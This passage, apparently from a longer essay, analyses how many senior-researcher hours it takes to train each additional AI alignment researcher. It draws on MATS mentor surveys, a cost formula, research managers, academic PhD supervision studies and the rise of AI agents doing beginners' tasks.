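| Building materials | The amount of material, however many people use it | Nanda described and rated the problems on his list |
| Keeping materials current | The speed at which the field changes | TransformerLens needed new maintainers when Nanda stopped |
| Choosing among applicants | The number of applications | 804 applicants reached MATS's mentors in summer 2026, for 126 offers |
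| Supervising | The number of newcomers accepted | Mentors meet MATS participants at least once a week |
| Reading weak work | The number of people who send something in | ARC judged 197 ELK proposals, of which 141 won nothing |

Selecting applicants can take a surprising amount of time. In winter 2023-24, MATS mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of their applicants. If each application took half an hour to read, a mentor would spend about 19 hours per place at the lowest rate and an hour and a half at the highest. Many mentors also set difficult questions. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show him their progress, which someone then had to review.

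MATS bought programming tests to save mentors some of this work. But it could afford them for only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to look at every application to decide who should take one. One mentor had a friend among the applicants and built a spreadsheet of scores to keep the choice fair. The mentor told Rocket and colleagues that the spreadsheet took a lot of time for little benefit.

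The time spent reading weak work is harder to measure, because few people record it. The 2022 contest for explanations of alignment research took its organisers and judges about three hours per entry, and Distill's editors spent far longer on each article.

### Senior hours per additional researcher

A formula puts these costs on one scale, the number of hours that senior researchers spend for each additional productive newcomer:

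(F/n + m) / (p − p₀)

F is the number of hours spent once on writing and updating materials, n is the number of people who use them, and m is the number of senior hours each user takes up. The chance that a user becomes a productive newcomer is p, and p₀ is the chance that the same person would have become one without help. The formula divides the hours spent per user by the increase in that user's chance of becoming productive.

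If a researcher spends 300 hours on a list of open problems, and 1,000 people use it without taking up any more of the researcher's time, the researcher has spent 300/1,000 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, per user. If the list raises each user's chance of becoming a researcher by 0.2 percentage points, it produces two additional researchers, at 300/2 = 150 hours each.

In the other case, a mentor prepares no materials but spends 60 hours on each newcomer, which raises the newcomer's chance of success by 30 percentage points. Each additional researcher therefore takes 60/0.3 = 200 hours of mentoring.

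The list looks slightly cheaper, but only because of the gains chosen for the example.

| Invented case | Hours if the gain is half as large | Hours at the stated gain | Hours if the gain is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of problems | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| Mentoring | 400 | 200 | 100 |

Nobody knows to within a factor of two how many researchers Nanda's list or MATS has added to the field. Programmes usually publish figures such as the share of alumni who work in AI safety, which don't show how many would have entered the field without the programme. Suppose that share is 80 per cent and each participant took 60 hours of senior researchers' time. Each additional researcher then took 600 hours if 70 per cent of participants would have entered the field anyway, but only 100 hours if 20 per cent would have.

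The gain from a list is also much harder to measure than the gain from a mentor. If 2 per cent of readers would succeed without the list and 2.2 per cent with it, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is many times the number who work in the field. A trial of mentoring would need fewer than 40 people in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 80 per cent. So people who write lists will probably never know whether the work was worthwhile. People who run mentored programmes could find out, but most haven't tried.

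The formula counts only whether someone becomes productive, so it ignores the months saved by a programme that mainly speeds people up, as MATS says it does. It also treats every senior hour as equally valuable. And it gives an average of senior time, which can mislead someone deciding what to do next. Once a list exists, another reader takes no more senior time until the list goes out of date, while each additional newcomer takes 60 hours of a mentor's time.

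The formula also leaves out anything the newcomer contributes. A newcomer who runs experiments the mentor wanted done saves the mentor some time, and those hours should be subtracted from m. How many hours newcomers save their mentors is one of the main disagreements about whether mentoring takes a lot of their time overall.

### What MATS's mentors gave up and got back

Participants in MATS's winter 2023-24 programme estimated that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, with a median of two. Over the ten weeks of research, that is 30 hours per participant using the average, or 20 using the median. If the programme raised each participant's chance of becoming a researcher by 30 percentage points, each additional researcher would take 67 to 100 hours of mentors' time, or 400 to 600 hours if the increase were only five points.

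The average implies about 1,900 hours for all 63 participants, roughly a full working year for one person. This total may count some hours more than once, because a mentor can meet several participants together. It also leaves out time mentors spent choosing applicants or thinking about projects on their own.

Of the MATS mentors Rocket and colleagues asked, 95 per cent said that taking on one more participant would have slowed their own projects, and 20 per cent said that it would have reduced the time they gave their other participants. When asked about the mentoring they had already done, 74 per cent said that it took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. Another 26 per cent said that they would have spent some of the time on projects they couldn't fit in during the programme. The programme had only 20 to 23 mentors, depending on how MATS counts them, so one mentor's answer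 changes these percentages by four or five points.

The survey shows that almost every mentor gave up some research, but not how much. Thirty hours spread over ten weeks might delay a paper by a week, or by much more if the meetings broke up the only long stretches the mentor had for thinking. Some mentors would otherwise have spent the time mentoring for another programme, whose newcomers lost that help instead.

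The benefits MATS mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Far fewer mentors than expected said MATS had advanced their particular agenda. MATS thinks first-time mentors had hoped for more than anyone could do in ten weeks.

A few mentors described larger returns. One said a project on benchmarks for interpretability would not have happened otherwise. Another credited participants in an earlier round with starting a line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy was able to hire a researcher for her agenda after an earlier round.

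Another mentor valued the practice at mentoring more than the research. They estimated that the programme had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and they planned to take two or three interns that summer when they might otherwise have taken one or two. On average, mentors thought their mentoring had improved by 18 per cent. If this is accurate, supervising newcomers also increases the supply of supervisors, another effect the formula leaves out.

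One mentor described a problem with counting any of this. They thought two fewer people would have had a place without their mentoring, but those two might not have been their own participants, at least one of whom had probably received another offer. Mentors add places, and the extra places benefit people near the cut-off.

MATS describes mentors' time as its limiting constraint, but its records don't clearly support this. In winter 2023-24 it could not afford as many participants as its mentors wanted, and most mentors got fewer than they had asked for. The 87 people who applied to mentor the following winter asked for 223 participants in total, when MATS expected to take about 80. Plenty of researchers were willing to give up the time, but MATS was short of money and of mentors whom its advisers rated highly.

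### Research managers

MATS tries to get more out of each hour with a mentor by giving some of the mentor's work to research managers, who help participants plan and solve practical problems but do not direct the research. MATS tested the role in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. Each week a manager asked each of Perez's participants about their progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a short report. Perez thought these reports gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins.

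From winter 2023-24, MATS offered managers to most participants. The managers helped them structure research plans, apply for grants, set up cloud computing and settle disagreements within a team. They also heard about problems that participants kept from their mentors. Participants had a reason to hide these, because a mentor's opinion helped decide who could stay on after the ten weeks. One mentor said they learned from the managers' reports about small doubts and dissatisfactions that they would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all.

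MATS asked both groups how large a grant they would have valued as much as the managers' help.

| Estimated effect of research management | Median mentor | Median participant |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Increase in the amount accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours over ten weeks | 4 | 10 |

Research management saved the median mentor four hours over ten weeks, or less than half an hour a week. Mentors had about three participants each, so this lowered m, the mentor's hours per participant, by a little over one hour out of 20 or 30. The totals MATS gives imply that only about 15 mentors answered.

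Research managers saved mentors little time, partly because they mostly did things that mentors would not have done. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves, 57 per cent said "probably not". Participants estimated that they gained about 1,200 productive hours in total, and mentors about 130. Research managers therefore seem to improve a newcomer's experience more than they reduce a mentor's workload. If they also improve the newcomer's chances (p), they reduce the mentor time needed for each additional researcher.

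Mentors who gained any hours valued the help at an average of $690 for each hour gained. That is high for time alone, so they probably also valued having better information about their participants. All these figures are guesses that people made at the end of a programme they had enjoyed, and Rocket and colleagues do not report what the managers cost. MATS was pleased enough to plan to hire three or four more managers.

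Forty per cent of mentors who had worked with a research manager wanted the manager to have more research experience. But people with enough experience to judge a project are also the people other organisations want as researchers, so employing them as research managers may also reduce the amount of research the field does.

### Why employers want people who need little supervision

Newcomers still need supervision after a programme ends, and their employer has to provide it. In the 2025 interviews by MATS, research leads said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality falls. Organisations with money to hire therefore looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

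In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview recorded around the start of 2026, Kidd said that once an organisation reaches a certain size, it asks whether a new employee is "good enough to warrant the extra management overhead". He believed that one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. Giving each person an hour a week would take about half of a normal working week, and giving each two hours, as the median MATS mentor did, would take nearly all of it.

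Kidd also said that the team was tripling in size every year. If a team grows from ten people to thirty in a year, at least twenty of the thirty have been there for less than a year. Such a team needs people who can soon supervise others, so someone who will need close help for a year is a poor fit, however promising.

A mentor's reference can show how much help a candidate needed, but some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Such short trials would make hiring easier, though they would probably do little to make anyone a better researcher.

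Some larger organisations had senior staff with time to supervise newcomers but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. Employers may find it easier to say they lack time to train people than to say the applicants aren't good enough, although Kidd reported hearing both.

Hiring only people who can already work independently is sensible for a single organisation, but if every organisation does it, few juniors get the experience they need to become independent, and the shortage of supervisors continues. An employer that trains a junior for a year pays for all of the training and may then lose them to a competitor. Fellowships solve part of this problem by having charitable funders pay, but their mentors come from the same small group of senior researchers.

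### What students cost their academic supervisors

Universities have faced the same trade-off for much longer. Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities* (2021) reports on a large survey in which supervisors spent an average of about 60 hours a year on each doctoral student, and second supervisors spent another 25. The main supervisor's share is a little over an hour a week, less than the median MATS participant got from a mentor. But a doctorate lasts for years, so the total is several times larger.

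*Safety in numbers?*, an opinion piece by a senior biologist, argues that supervising each student properly takes at least 10 per cent of a laboratory head's working time. In a working year of 1,800 hours, that would be 180 hours, three times the British average. The biologist concludes that nobody should supervise more than five doctoral students at once. In the 2021 survey of British supervisors, 94 per cent wanted no more than six students and 57 per cent preferred three or four, according to Wonkhe's *phd supervisors need better support recognition and reward*.

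Supervisors of less advanced students report fewer hours. In *Evaluation of the medical student research programme in Norwegian medical schools*, 80 per cent of supervisors said they had spent less than 40 hours on supervision in the past year, and 9 per cent said more than 80.

Universities undercount this work as well. Only about half of the British supervisors surveyed in 2021 said their workload formally included the time they spent with doctoral students. The UK Council for Graduate Education's *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024 Report* quotes the council's chair on a "systemic mismatch" between the hours supervisors spend and the hours their universities allow for.

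Academics disagree about whether supervising students is worth the time. UKCGE's *The Impact of Supervision on Research Quality* found that 80 per cent of 5,174 supervisors thought supervising improved their own research. More than half frequently wrote papers with their students. Even in the arts and humanities, where joint papers are much less common, 78 per cent reported a benefit, so the benefit can't come only from extra publications. However, supervisors who give up a lot of time for students may want to believe it helps them.

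Evidence from American mathematics is stronger because it doesn't rely on opinions. Soon after China opened to the world in 1978, Chinese students began arriving in American doctoral programmes. They were more likely to work with advisers of Chinese heritage, so these advisers gained access to many talented students for reasons unrelated to their own recent work. *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (Borjas, Doran and Shen, 2018) found that these advisers then published more, both with co-authors and alone. Comparable advisers without Chinese heritage took on fewer students and published less.

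Good doctoral students thus seem to add more to an adviser's output than they take away. But Borjas and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that one group's gains almost exactly matched the other's losses, because mathematics departments had a roughly fixed number of places. A programme such as MATS also divides a limited number of newcomers among its mentors, so if an excellent participant helps one mentor publish more, the mentor who would otherwise have had that person may publish less.

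Undergraduates seem to give senior researchers much less in return for their time. *High impact* (Giuliano, Kimbell and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 244 psychology academics, many chosen because they did a lot of research with undergraduates. On a five-point scale, these academics rated their enjoyment of working with undergraduates at 4.56, but its benefits relative to its drawbacks at only 3.08, close to the middle. Less enthusiastic academics would probably have given a lower rating. In the paper's review of earlier research, lack of time is the barrier academics mention most often.

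In *Reasons for Economics Professors to Work with Undergraduates on Research*, an economics professor calls undergraduates "at best a net zero" as research assistants. They can search the literature, clean data and run analyses, but a good mentor has to check everything and explain the mistakes. The professor advises academics without a permanent post to avoid research projects with undergraduates if they are worried about publishing enough.

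Students make up for the time their supervisors spend on them when they already have some training and stay long enough to use it. Many participants in alignment fellowships have research experience, and some are more skilled than a typical doctoral student, but a ten-week programme ends at about the time when a newcomer starts to need less help. Longer placements would give mentors more in return for their time, and MATS's extension, which involves less frequent supervision, probably does this.

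Studies of students' later careers give no clearer picture of the gain, p − p₀, than studies in alignment do. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) found in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* that the students of more successful mentors were less likely to stay in academia, and suggested that large, competitive groups may drive people out. But *Dissertation Paths*, a study of eight highly selective economics departments, found that research by former students grew in line with the number enrolled, with no sign that larger classes did harm.

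*Dissertation Paths* found that the students of productive economists also published more. But when it compared whole departments, it found much weaker evidence that the advisers had caused this. Successful advisers seem to attract students who would have done well with almost anyone, and even years of publication records were not enough to clearly separate the effect of teaching from the ability of the students.

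### Giving beginners' tasks to AI agents

A supervisor who gives a student a project gets both a result and a trained student. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay about astrophysics, describes a hypothetical new professor who gives two doctoral students a problem each. Either problem would take the professor a month or two, but the professor expects each student to need about a year.

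Supervising a student for a year takes a professor 60 hours, at the British average. Doing the student's project alone would take the professor a month or two, or perhaps 160 to 320 hours, so supervising saves at least 100 hours. But if an AI agent could do the same project and the professor needed only ten hours to instruct it and check the result, supervising the student would take 50 more hours of the professor's time than using the agent. The student might learn just as much as before, but the professor would no longer need the student to get the project done.

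In *Two regrettable rules for junior scholars*, Fletcher advises young academics to use AI rather than students for tasks such as debugging code, producing exploratory graphs and sorting through papers. He says AI is faster, often "ludicrously cheaper", and requires little training or coordination. He doesn't think it replaces students as intellectual collaborators. But many students begin with routine tasks and become collaborators later.

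Alignment researchers have an additional reason to use agents: many expect that safety research won't move quickly enough without AI. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that the field should already be automating its work, and distinguishes automating processes that people have designed from automating research itself, including having ideas. Much of what beginners do, such as running a known method on a new model, falls in the first category. In spring 2026, David Demitri Africa forecast that agents would manage tasks that take a person about two days by October 2026, and four or five days by April 2027. Nanda's shorter beginner problems take about four or five days.

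Nobody seems to have measured how often senior alignment researchers now give an agent a task that they would once have given a newcomer. The closest evidence comes from interviews by MATS, in which teams at some leading AI companies said that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features alone. Mentors with access to agents that cost a few dollars an hour have little practical reason to wait for a beginner's results, although they may still want a beginner for other reasons.

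According to the essay about the two students, the project matters less than the year of mistakes that makes someone a scientist. *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (Mol, 2026) lists the loss of skills among six threats that AI agents pose to academic science. Neither essay provides data, but Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers offers some support for their concern. Employers want people who can tell when an agent's work is wrong, and today's senior researchers mostly learned this by doing the work themselves.

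Agents could also reduce the time senior researchers spend on supervision. A newcomer who can ask an agent about error messages and library commands at any hour can use meetings to discuss what to try next. The time saved may be modest, because MATS participants already got only two or three hours of supervision a week, and the better mentors presumably spent little of it on error messages.

Checking agents' work also takes senior researchers' time. An agent can produce more experiments in a night than a researcher can read in a week, and some will contain errors that are hard to spot. Whoever checks them reads weak work, as a mentor does, but trains nobody. Newcomers could do some of this checking and build their judgement, if someone first taught them what to look for. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected coding agents to increase the demand for people who can manage others,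 because a lack of technical skill would hold back fewer projects.

If agents take over the routine experiments, each newcomer will save the mentor less time, and the case for mentoring will depend more on what the newcomer does later. In winter 2023-24, before agents could do much of this work, "helping new researchers" was already among the benefits mentors named most often.
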